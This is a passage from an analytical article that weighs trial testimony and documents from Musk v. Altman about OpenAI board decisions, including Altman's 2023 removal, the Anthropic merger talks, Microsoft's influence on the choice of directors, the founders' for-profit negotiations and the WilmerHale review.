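D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, helped negotiate his return and then sat on the new board. Sutskever remembers him as the person who most likely asked for the memo. His testimony would be more useful than almost anyone's, but Heath's list of unsealed depositions does not include him, and the main press reports of the trial quote no trial testimony from him. He did not immediately respond when WIRED asked him about Brockman's testimony.

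Other people's evidence gives a partial picture of D'Angelo's role. Brockman said he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him sit out some of its business, after D'Angelo's company Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. D'Angelo may therefore have had his own grievance by November 2023. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently a set of directors under whom Altman could return. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the configuration would not work. Because Altman wrote the text at the time, it is good evidence that D'Angelo was acting as a go-between, but it doesn't show what D'Angelo thought of the decision to remove Altman.

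D'Angelo's staying on the board does not show that he came to think the dismissal was a mistake, since he could equally have stayed to make sure that someone who had voted for it remained.

### The warning that OpenAI would collapse

After the dismissal, the directors met OpenAI's executives. Sutskever testified that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He paraphrased Toner as replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

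Sutskever is the only witness whose published testimony describes the exchange, but a letter from the time supports his account. On 20 November, OpenAI's employees wrote that the board had told the leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The letter, later a trial exhibit, did not name Toner. Sutskever and Murati both signed it, so it is not independent of the people in the room, but it shows that the accusation was circulating within three days and that Sutskever did not invent it for the lawsuit.

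The remark is easier to defend as a statement about a charity, though it sounds reckless and OpenAI's lawyers had an interest in making it sound that way. The board's duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director could consistently believe that a company which had stopped serving that purpose should not survive. Sutskever's recollection of one sentence doesn't show whether Toner thought OpenAI had reached that point.

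The witnesses also leave it unclear who organised the staff's resistance. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and threaten to resign. Both were passing on what others had told them, so phone records would be better evidence than either account. Calls probably went in both directions.

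### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, on a board call on Saturday 18 November or possibly the Sunday. He was also on a second call, with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from the company. He remembered Anthropic's leaders expressing excitement and raising practical difficulties. The discussions were "extremely" brief. He believed the difficulties ended them, but didn't know what those difficulties were.

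Toner, too, testified that the board discussed a merger and the possibility of Dario Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive, and she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", Field and Lopatto report.

Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. His next sentence included the phrase "they reached out with a proposal", but given his uncertainty, this doesn't establish that Anthropic made the first move. Reuters reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about both the job and a merger and that he had declined. That is some evidence that the board made the approach, but the sources were anonymous and may not have been on the calls. Emails or phone messages between Toner and the Amodeis would settle who approached whom.

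Sutskever's evidence about the other directors is also uncertain. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger and found the others "a lot more supportive". He recalled Toner as the most supportive, but couldn't say definitively whether anyone had advocated the merger. Because he strongly opposed it, he may have mistaken willingness to discuss it for enthusiasm. Toner described the merger as one difficult option among several, so her account and his could be of the same conversation.

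The timing of the merger proposal matters more than how much enthusiasm there was for it, because the merger could have been a motive if the directors had been negotiating with Anthropic before they dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified that the proposal came on the weekend after the dismissal. When Eddy asked him about outreach from Anthropic to board members in November, Sutskever said he had heard only speculation. His testimony does not support the theory that the directors removed Altman to hand the company to a competitor.

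### Murati's messages to both sides

Murati was interim chief executive for about two days and was in contact with the directors, Altman and Microsoft throughout. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her staff about the concerns she had taken to the board. Field reports that, in Toner's view, Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

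Murati's texts contradict at least part of that description. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, in which she told him what was happening with the board. She said that the outlook was "directionally very bad", that the directors did not want him at their meeting, and that his replacement would be a "rando twitch guy", meaning Shear. She hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". Her name was first on the employees' petition, and on Monday morning she told Scott that Sutskever had signed it too and that they were close to getting the board to resign.

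By Sunday evening Murati was working for Altman's return. Toner's word "passive" may be fair for Friday and Saturday, or it may reflect what Murati let the directors see. The texts do not show her motive. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman back. She also testified that her problems with him continued after he returned. These positions are compatible, because someone can think that a chief executive manages badly and that his sudden removal would wreck the company.

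The same texts also bear on whether the board explained its decision. According to Parameter, Nadella said he never got a specific explanation for the dismissal beyond the public statement, and Altman testified that the board gave him little justification and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". Murati testified that the board had not been transparent about the dismissal. But that weekend she wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", so they had evidently explained themselves to her by Sunday night, at least orally.

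In their letter, the employees complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations. That may have been true of what the board gave the leadership team. But the complaint is strange coming from Murati and Sutskever, who both signed the letter, because Sutskever had written a 52-page memo and Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. The directors could have answered the complaint by releasing the memo, but that would have exposed both of their sources.

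### Microsoft and the choice of directors

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a board call, so the directors were talking to him again less than a day after they dismissed him. That evening Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had the papers ready to create a subsidiary that could support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Nadella later testified that hiring Altman's team was not his preferred outcome, but that he feared losing them to a competitor.

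On Tuesday 21 November, Altman and the Microsoft executives discussed in a message thread who should sit on a new OpenAI board. GeekWire reported on the thread in January 2026, when the rejected candidates' names were still redacted, and named many of them after Nadella's testimony in May. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

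Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof that Microsoft controlled a charity's board on which it had no seat. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. The messages give each side something:

- Altman asked whether one candidate would "be ok with you", and Nadella answered "No". This supports Nadella on who was asking, but it also suggests that Altman would not go ahead without Microsoft's approval.
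- Smith called Summers "too risky", and Summers joined the board anyway. Smith's objection was therefore not a veto.
- Microsoft put forward 14 names, Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reports. Only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director, and not until March 2024.

GeekWire described Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". That is more than the thread proves, because nobody knows whether the outgoing directors would have accepted Greene or Gordon. Altman's final question to the executives, "can you guys live with it?", shows that he wanted their consent, but not that the directors knew he was asking for it.

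Molo asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested in the thread had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors with the maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing. If Toner and McCauley are right about why they acted, Nadella, the most influential outsider in the negotiations, either misunderstood the dispute or did not share their view of it.

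Nadella (2023) told the public in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board". He did not mention that he and his colleagues had discussed the candidates with Altman. What he said was accurate, but someone who read only the statement would not know that Microsoft had played a part.

GeekWire wrote in its first account that a deal took shape "by evening", but it timed Altman's message thanking the executives for their help at 2:38 p.m. Printed message threads sometimes use a different time zone from the one the participants were in, which may explain the discrepancy. The exhibit's time zone needs checking before anyone uses it to reconstruct the order of events that day.

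### Why the directors gave way

Sutskever testified at his deposition that he withdrew his support for Altman's dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", and he told the jurors that he signed the letter to prevent that. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, he had earlier raised concerns about Altman because OpenAI could be "destroyed". He may have said both, but the deposition extract is verbatim and concerns his later change of position.

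With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote Sutskever after he changed his mind. Murati told Scott early on Monday that the board was close to resigning. Scott replied, "For real this time?", which suggests that he had heard it before. The directors held out until late on Tuesday.

By then more than 700 employees were threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Toner said in December 2023 that a company lawyer had also put pressure on her, using an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She said this in public, not under oath, and the lawyer might describe the conversation differently.

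These pressures make the outcome easy to understand, but they are not the directors' own explanation. Reports of Toner's and McCauley's depositions focus on the dismissal and include no reason from either of them for agreeing to leave. Sutskever was asked directly why the board resigned, but his answer is missing from the published pages.

The directors probably obtained concessions in exchange for resigning, though only they or the negotiators could confirm that. Under the terms Altman described to Microsoft on the Tuesday, he would return as chief executive without a board seat, D'Angelo would stay on the board, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith warned Altman that Summers would be deciding his future. Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept it to save the company. He wrote this privately to allies, which makes it convincing evidence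 that he disliked the terms.

### What people wrote about the reasons at the time

The best evidence of the board's reasoning is what the directors wrote before anyone expected a trial. According to Lopatto, Sutskever testified that they chose the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully. In a second statement on Sunday 19 November, quoted by Field, they called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

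The directors' statement is close to what Toner and McCauley said under oath two years later. They may have added examples since, but they did not make up their complaint about oversight to use in Musk's lawsuit. The statement can't show that the complaint was justified, and the directors wrote it while they were under attack.

When Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the employees' letter, she replied that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was trying to build). If she was reporting their views accurately, his lack of candour mattered to the directors because they were worried about leaving him in charge of a powerful technology. This would connect their public statements with the safety incidents McCauley confirmed. But Murati was writing in the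 middle of the night to a man she was trying to help, and she may have been exaggerating out of frustration.

Microsoft's executives had another theory. On the Sunday morning, Scott emailed colleagues that their "best understanding" was that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss, over a variety of issues. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that publishes documents from lawsuits, presented this in its headline as the real reason for the dismissal. Scott had not been at the board's meetings, so his email is evidence of what Microsoft believed when it chose to support Altman. Nadella's testimony that there may have been some "jealousies" is the same kind of evidence.

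Together, these documents and the testimony establish that four directors agreed to remove Altman, that they gave his lack of candour as the reason from the start, and that Toner and McCauley understood this as a long series of incidents. The public has, at best, recollections of how much weight each incident carried, whether the directors considered anything short of dismissal, and what D'Angelo thought. No minutes, notes or messages among the directors have become public from the conversations in which the four made up their minds.

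## What testimony shows about other OpenAI board decisions

*Musk v. Altman* also produced evidence about OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, its control over model releases, an energy contract, Musk's takeover bid and the 2025 restructuring. Surviving emails show the founders arguing about the for-profit move. For most of the other matters, the public has testimony from one or two witnesses and few documents.

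### The founders' talks about a for-profit arm

In 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiated over whether OpenAI should have a for-profit company and who would control it, and all four have testified about this. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of their emails and texts, with some passages blacked out. The company chose messages that helped its case, but at least one, from November 2015, later became a trial exhibit. In it, Musk suggested an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit".

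The emails show fairly well how the talks went. In July 2017 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of the year and then become a for-profit that also made hardware. Musk called for "the next step" in August, and in September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), which the founders called a "b-corp". On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever objected that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, after Musk had left the board.

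Musk therefore knew by the summer of 2017 that Brockman wanted a for-profit, and he helped plan one. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever similarly testified to the jury that Musk did not object to the idea but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests.

How much control Musk wanted is harder to say. OpenAI's commentary quotes his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but omits the words that follow in the email, "but this will change quickly". He proposed that he appoint four directors and the other founders three, on a board that would grow to 12 or perhaps 16, reducing his share of the seats from 57 percent to a third or a quarter. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he told jurors he had also meant his majority stake to dilute quickly. But under the same proposal,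 a new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have stopped the board from growing. The email therefore supports Musk's account of what he intended, but also the other founders' account of what the terms would have allowed.

Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity and later asked for less, but always for a majority (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). A text from Zilis supports the claim that Musk wanted a majority. She told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent. The 90 percent figure and the story that Musk spoke of passing OpenAI on to his children seem to rest on Altman's memory.

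In their email of 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgments, and that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. This was six years before Sutskever voted to remove him. Their complaint was about Altman's motives, though, and in the same email they praised him for standing up to Musk.

These messages show negotiations among four founders rather than a board decision. The main documents missing are the board's 2019 resolution creating the for-profit subsidiary and whatever the directors read before passing it.

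### Brockman's private journal

Musk's lawyers relied on entries that Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017. A private note is usually better evidence of what its writer wanted than his testimony years later. Brockman wrote the entries for himself, more than six years before Musk first sued. By the time he testified in 2026, he had a large stake in OpenAI to protect and had been through months of litigation over what the entries meant. For similar reasons, federal evidence rules make an exception to the hearsay ban for a statement of what someone intends or feels at the time, but generally not for a statement of what that person remembers.

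The journal is weaker evidence of what other people said in the meetings Brockman described, and it can't show what anyone told Musk. People also use journals to try out thoughts, so a sentence may record an idea that the writer soon dropped.

Quoting single lines makes this worse, as the table below shows by comparing Musk's court filing with the longer passages OpenAI printed in reply. The first row comes from notes of a September 2017 call, and the others come from notes dated 6 November.

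| What Musk's filing quoted | What the longer text adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | In the same sentence, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp" | Reverses the point |
| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | It was "not super clear how we get there", and Sutskever could be "made happy in the non-profit world" | Turns a plan into a preference |
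| Musk could correctly complain that "we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit | The sentence ends "just without him" | Changes what they would have hidden |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from [Musk]" | Brockman introduces this as a "realization" after a meeting with Musk | Changes little, since he was already calling it wrong |

OpenAI says that Musk was demanding a commitment to the nonprofit, and that Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to agree and then set up a for-profit without him. By its account, they never agreed, so nobody lied. Brockman's journal partly supports this. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He then drafted something they could tell Musk instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

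But a few lines later Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", which is not in the draft. He was careful not to make a false promise, but was apparently planning to keep something important from Musk. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing that line. Its extract still has a gap in the middle and leaves out parts of the entry that its commentary quotes, including a ranked list of options. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* adds that Brockman wrote the November entry, later Exhibit 161, before and after a pivotal meeting with Musk. Neighbouring lines may reflect different moods, so anyone quoting one should read the whole exhibit.

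The judge made her own comparison when she let the fraud claims go forward in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she cited an email of September 2017 in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". She also cited Brockman's note from two months later. The contrast was a good reason to let a jury decide, but it doesn't prove that Brockman deceived Musk. Zilis was passing on his views second-hand, and he could have changed his mind by November. (Bloomberg calls her a fellow board member, but she did not join the board until 2020.)

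Brockman told the jurors that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). His refusal in the journal to say he was committed to this fits that testimony, though he could have given Musk looser assurances earlier. He also testified that he, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board, and that he and Sutskever decided against it (Lopatto, 2026). The journal directly supports this account, since he wrote at the time that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". This is unusually good evidence of a decision not to act, which boards seldom record.

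### Campbell on GPT-4 in India

In an email that Musk answered in November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Only the bylaws could show whether OpenAI adopted this requirement.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about a lapse in the later system, when a version of GPT-4 went out in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but thought OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low.

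Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and she had left OpenAI after learning that it would dissolve her team, so she had some reason to be critical. But she played down the danger of the deployment, and under cross-examination she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's xAI. Both concessions make her account of the lapse more believable. The transcript should show whether she dealt with the deployment herself or heard about it from colleagues.

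As an employee, Campbell could not say what the directors knew, but McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to disclose a GPT-4 test in India was one of the reasons for his dismissal. They were probably describing the same event. Together, their accounts make it likely that the model was deployed before review and that at least one director held this against Altman. They don't establish who approved the deployment, or when Altman learned that the review had not happened. The places to look for that would be the DSB's records for GPT-4 and OpenAI's messages with Microsoft from that period.

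### Kolter on the two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the safety of OpenAI's releases. He told the jurors that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the live log by Field and Lopatto. The log entry doesn't give the models' names, the dates, the length of the delays requested or the outcomes. No committee minutes, letter or email about either request is known to be public, so for now the claim depends on his testimony alone.

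The entry's headline also describes the committee as formally delaying releases, but Kolter testified only that it requested delays. OpenAI's management could have agreed, negotiated a shorter delay or refused.

Kolter's sworn count is useful evidence even without details, because he chairs the committee and has first-hand knowledge of its formal acts. OpenAI's lawyers would also have known from the company's files if the number was wrong. It is reasonable to believe the committee asked for a delay at least twice before he testified in May 2026. He said "formally", which suggests that a written record exists and leaves room for informal requests he didn't count.

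The count is weak evidence of how strict the committee is. Two requests in five reviews would suggest an active committee, while two in fifty could mean either that it was lenient or that few models needed delaying. Kolter is also a current director with an interest in showing that oversight works, and a bare number is hard to test in cross-examination. Asking which models were delayed, for how long and what changed would have revealed far more.

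He can't have been referring to the best-known recent delay, which came four months after his testimony. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model and date are known in that case, but OpenAI's decision to wait is not evidence that the committee asked it to.

According to Courthouse News, Taylor, the board's chair, testified that the nonprofit and for-profit boards had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's. Kolter therefore has no vote on the board of the company whose models his committee reviews. This could make him more independent of commercial pressure, or it could leave him out of the discussions in which the company sets its release dates. Minutes of both boards from the weeks around the two requests would help show which.

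### Zilis on the Helion contract

Zilis gave a rare account of the board handling an ordinary conflict of interest. While she was a director, the board considered a large energy supply agreement with Helion, a fusion company that had not shown it could produce power at scale. Altman and Brockman had financial interests in Helion. According to Wang, Zilis testified that the board knew of these interests and that neither man voted on approval, but that the proposal struck her as "super out of left field" and gave her a bad feeling.

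Zilis was there, so her evidence is first-hand. Her testimony about disclosure is the most reliable part because it helps Altman, even though her loyalties lay with Musk. But not voting is only one safeguard. Altman could still have proposed the deal, chosen what the directors read about it or stayed in the room while they discussed it. Board minutes could settle much of this.

### Taylor on Musk's bid

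A collection of trial exhibits on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes two documents about the 2025 takeover bid. On 3 February Musk texted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask whether he would consider "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". A week later Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent eight OpenAI directors a letter of intent in which a group led by xAI offered $97.375 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. The letter is strong evidence of what the directors received, but the collection's editors wrote the summaries, so it is better to quote the linked originals.

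Taylor announced on 14 February 2025, in a public statement not made under oath, that the board had unanimously rejected the bid. At trial he testified that the offer had surprised him because for-profit investors were trying to buy a nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", as Hairsine reports. This is first-hand evidence of Taylor's reaction, but it doesn't show what the other directors thought or how they voted. Presenting "unanimously" as sworn testimony would require finding the word in the transcript. Both the Monday and Tuesday transcripts need searching, because Courthouse News reports that Taylor testified on the Monday and Hairsine reports that he testified on the Tuesday.

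"Unanimously" could include the vote of Altman, who was a director, or mean only that everyone who took part agreed. Whether he voted matters because a sale to Musk would probably have cost him his job, and he had publicly turned the offer down on the day it arrived.

Taylor had also chaired Twitter's board when Musk agreed to buy the company and then tried to withdraw, and he dealt with Musk directly through the court fight that followed, according to Fortune (2025). That experience may have biased him, but it also gave him a sound reason to wonder whether a signed offer from Musk would lead to a completed purchase. There is no public evidence that the directors discussed this.

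The US District Court for the Northern District of California admitted evidence about the bid because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were at issue. The lawyers therefore had more reason to ask why Musk made the offer than how the board assessed it. The public record contains no minutes of the board's decision, no advice from bankers and no comparison of the price with what the nonprofit might get in a restructuring.

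### The restructuring of 2025

That comparison mattered because the directors were already planning a restructuring. OpenAI at first intended the nonprofit to give up control of the business, then announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep it. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit received a stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

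The parties' joint stipulation, a list of 56 undisputed facts, includes a timeline of the deal. A stipulation is about the safest source for dates in a lawsuit, but it doesn't include anyone's reasons. The record doesn't show why the directors changed course between the first plan and the second, which is one of its most important gaps.

The most serious criticism came from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side. According to the Mendocino Voice, he testified that in both the 2023 Microsoft investment and the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return. If that is right, the directors failed at a basic part of their job. But Schizer took no part in either decision, and he based his opinions on facts he assumed Molo would prove. At least one of those assumptions was doubtful. Schizer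 assumed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Murati's testimony suggests that the DSB did review it.

OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, responded that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. Neither answer shows what the directors examined before they approved the terms. The nonprofit could have ended up with a large stake even if the directors were careless, especially if the company's value rose afterwards. The relevant evidence would be a valuation prepared for the nonprofit and a record of who negotiated for it when nearly all its directors also sat on the other board.

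The lawsuit was badly suited to producing such evidence. Musk originally brought 26 claims, including three derivative claims on behalf of the nonprofit, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those three because Musk had no standing to sue for the nonprofit. That left nobody in the case suing to protect the nonprofit's own interests, the way Boeing's shareholders had sued for their company. The judge also barred OpenAI's witnesses from describing in detail its negotiations with the attorneys general.

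### Why the removal has a better record

The table runs from the best record to the weakest.

| Decision | Main witnesses | Public documents | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit talks, 2017–2019 | All four founders | Emails, texts, journal entries | The board's 2019 resolution and papers |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Three of the four directors who voted for it, Altman, executives | Public statements, texts with outsiders, parts of a memo | Messages among the directors; D'Angelo's account |
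| Musk's bid, 2025 | Taylor | The offer letter, Musk's texts | How the directors assessed it |
| Restructuring, 2025 | Taylor; Schizer as an expert | An agreed timeline | The valuation and the nonprofit's negotiators |
| GPT-4 in India | Campbell, McCauley | None known | DSB records |
| Helion contract | Zilis | None known | Minutes and terms |
| Requests to delay models | Kolter | None known | Everything except the number |

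The founders' talks are the best documented because the people making the decision wrote to one another about it and their messages became public. The best documents about the removal come mostly from people outside the board.

Even so, far more is known about the removal than about any routine oversight. Musk's lawyers wanted to use the removal as evidence against Altman and obtained a court order for documents about it. The crisis also drew in Microsoft, an interim chief executive and hundreds of employees, who texted and emailed one another for days. Copies of documents missing from OpenAI's files could turn up in Sutskever's or Microsoft's.

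After the board fired Altman, the participants fell out or left. Toner and McCauley had a decision to defend, and lawyers on each side wanted to find weaknesses in the other side's account. By contrast, a committee's request to delay a release may involve only a handful of people, all still at OpenAI and bound to keep its business confidential. If management agrees, nobody has a reason to sue or send an angry text. The main record is then likely to be the committee's own minutes, which OpenAI has no duty to publish.

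## The unpublished WilmerHale review set against the sworn record

Several of the people who testified about Altman's removal had already given their accounts to WilmerHale, a large American law firm that investigated the episode for OpenAI's new board in the winter of 2023–24. The firm had access to company files and to people on both sides of the dispute. The public has seen only a summary of about 400 words, which OpenAI published on 8 March 2024. The board committee that had hired the firm released the summary, so the wording of the findings may be the committee's rather than WilmerHale's.

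### Who ran the inquiry and what it covered

The committee retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, nine days after the new board took over. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, said that Taylor and Summers had hired the firm. An investigation had been part of the agreement for Altman's return, so both men knew when they joined the board that they would have to deal with one.

WilmerHale's instructions covered the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The firm examined management and governance complaints that had reached the old directors, along with other issues it found itself. It conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the firm interviewed him. The committee said that current and former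 directors cooperated. They very probably included D'Angelo, whose account is missing from the public court record.

These numbers are respectable, but they don't show whose files the firm searched. Much of the crisis took place in text messages, some probably on private phones, which a law firm working for a company can't seize. It can't put anyone under oath either. The committee wrote that "many" employees cooperated, so some may not have.

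Critics have questioned whether Taylor and Summers were independent enough to commission the inquiry. *eDiscovery Today* (2026) puts "independent" in quotation marks and states that Altman and Nadella selected the two men together after Altman's reinstatement. The surviving messages, however, show that Altman and Nadella discussed candidates before the deal was done. They also show Altman complaining about the terms, which suggests that he had not chosen the men who would commission the inquiry.

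A better objection is that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the same agreement that brought Altman back. If they had decided that his removal was necessary, they would have had to undo that agreement, a few months after most of the staff had threatened to leave over his firing. Even honest people would have felt pressure to avoid that. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but when Eddy asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been too removed from it to judge.

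### Why there is probably no report

WilmerHale probably never wrote a report, although press stories often mention an unpublished one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman's record for *The New Yorker* in April 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of their article, the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings. That fits the committee's 2024 account, in which WilmerHale "briefed" it several times on the review's progress and conclusions. The committee did not mention receiving a document.

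Toner and McCauley seem to have assumed that a written report existed. In their *Economist* article of May 2024, they complained that OpenAI had not released the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. They had left the board by then and were in no position to know what form the findings took.

*The New Yorker*'s reporting has not been tested in court. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes an article based partly on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. When Molo tried to bring up the article while cross-examining Altman, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. Testimony from Taylor, Summers or a WilmerHale partner would be the best evidence of whether a written report exists.

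An oral report also means fewer people know the findings. WilmerHale briefed the committee, which then made a recommendation to the full board. The other directors may have heard the conclusions only from Taylor and Summers, and Summers left the board in November 2025.

Some written records of the review almost certainly survive, because lawyers take notes at interviews and prepare outlines for briefings, and committees normally keep minutes. A search for "the WilmerHale report" could miss all of these.

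### How the review came up in the lawsuit

Hixson's July 2025 order for documents about the dismissal could cover the emails WilmerHale had read, because a company cannot make an existing email privileged by giving it to a lawyer. The firm's interview notes and briefings have a stronger claim to privilege because lawyers created them to advise a client. No motion to compel WilmerHale's findings has surfaced, and no published order decides whether they are privileged.

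The main dispute was whether the jury should hear about the review at all, and Musk wanted to exclude it. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports his argument that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to examine the inquiry's scope and independence. He also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts themselves.

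According to the March order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Musk also objected to "selective privilege disclosures". Courts generally don't let a party rely on the helpful part of its lawyers' work while using privilege to withhold the rest. Musk's objection suggests that OpenAI had withheld something, but this is a litigant's description, and Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on the objection.

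She didn't need to, because she kept the investigation's scope and nature out of the trial to avoid "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She saw no basis for admitting the press release either. The ruling protected Musk from an argument he could not easily answer. It also kept out most of what the trial might have revealed about how WilmerHale worked.

### The findings against the testimony

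The jury's later evidence still allows a comparison, because the witnesses described the events that the firm had investigated.

| Finding in OpenAI's summary | Sworn evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal | Toner and McCauley said they had lost confidence in what he told them | Good, though the summary does not assign fault |
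| The board's statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons | Both described a lack of candour and resistance to oversight | Good |
| The directors expected to ease management problems and did not foresee the upheaval | Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly | Good, but he speaks only for himself |
| They acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry | Sutskever called the process rushed; Toner conceded gaps in the preparation | Good |
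| They gave key stakeholders no advance notice | Toner conceded that they had not consulted Microsoft or other investors | Good |
| Altman had no opportunity to respond | Toner conceded this | Good |
| They had discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" | Witnesses disagree about his conduct | Testimony alone cannot settle a judgment |
| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security | McCauley accepted several safety-related incidents as factors | Only on a narrow reading |
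| It did not arise from concerns about finances or statements to investors, customers or partners | No prominent testimony gives these as the reason | No clear conflict |

The agreement is limited corroboration because the same people supplied both sets of evidence. Sutskever spoke to WilmerHale and later to the lawyers in the case, and the other directors from the old board probably did too. If he misremembered the process in the same way each time, the summary and the deposition would match and both be wrong. Toner's concessions are the best support for the findings about process, since she had a strong reason to say that the board had been thorough.

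Sutskever's long dissatisfaction with Altman is consistent with the finding of a shortened timetable, because the board as a whole could still have decided in a hurry once he raised his concerns with the others. The summary doesn't say when the board began deliberating, so readers can't tell from it what WilmerHale meant by an "abridged" timeframe.

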